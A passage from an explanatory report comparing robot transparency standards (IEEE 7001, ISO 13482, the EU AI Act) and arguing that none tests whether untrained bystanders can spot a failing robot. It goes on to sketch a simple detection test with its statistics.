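| IEEE 7001-2021 | Published | No | Inferring, and perhaps judging |
| ISO 13482 | Published in 2014 | No | None directly |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties postponed | Yes, once they apply | Judging and acting, for assigned overseers only |

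Hardly anything in the last column concerns judging whether the robot is making a mistake, which is the step where bystanders most need help.

The tests that go with these instruments have the same gap. None of the instruments in the table appears to include a test of whether untrained people can tell a failing robot from a working one. GTB's June draft requires a front marker lamp to shine at 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 at night, which an engineer can measure in a laboratory. ISO's guidance on visual signals has less than a page on evaluation of any kind.

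A manufacturer could run a basic test without much difficulty by showing people who have never seen the robot a mixture of normal runs and staged failures, and recording whether they notice each failure in time to act. If all 14 people tested noticed, it would be fairly safe to conclude that more than 80% of similar people would, since a detection rate of 80% would produce that result only about 4% of the time (0.8^14 ≈ 0.04). The same people would also have to leave the robot alone when it was working normally, because otherwise a robot that alarmed everyone would pass.
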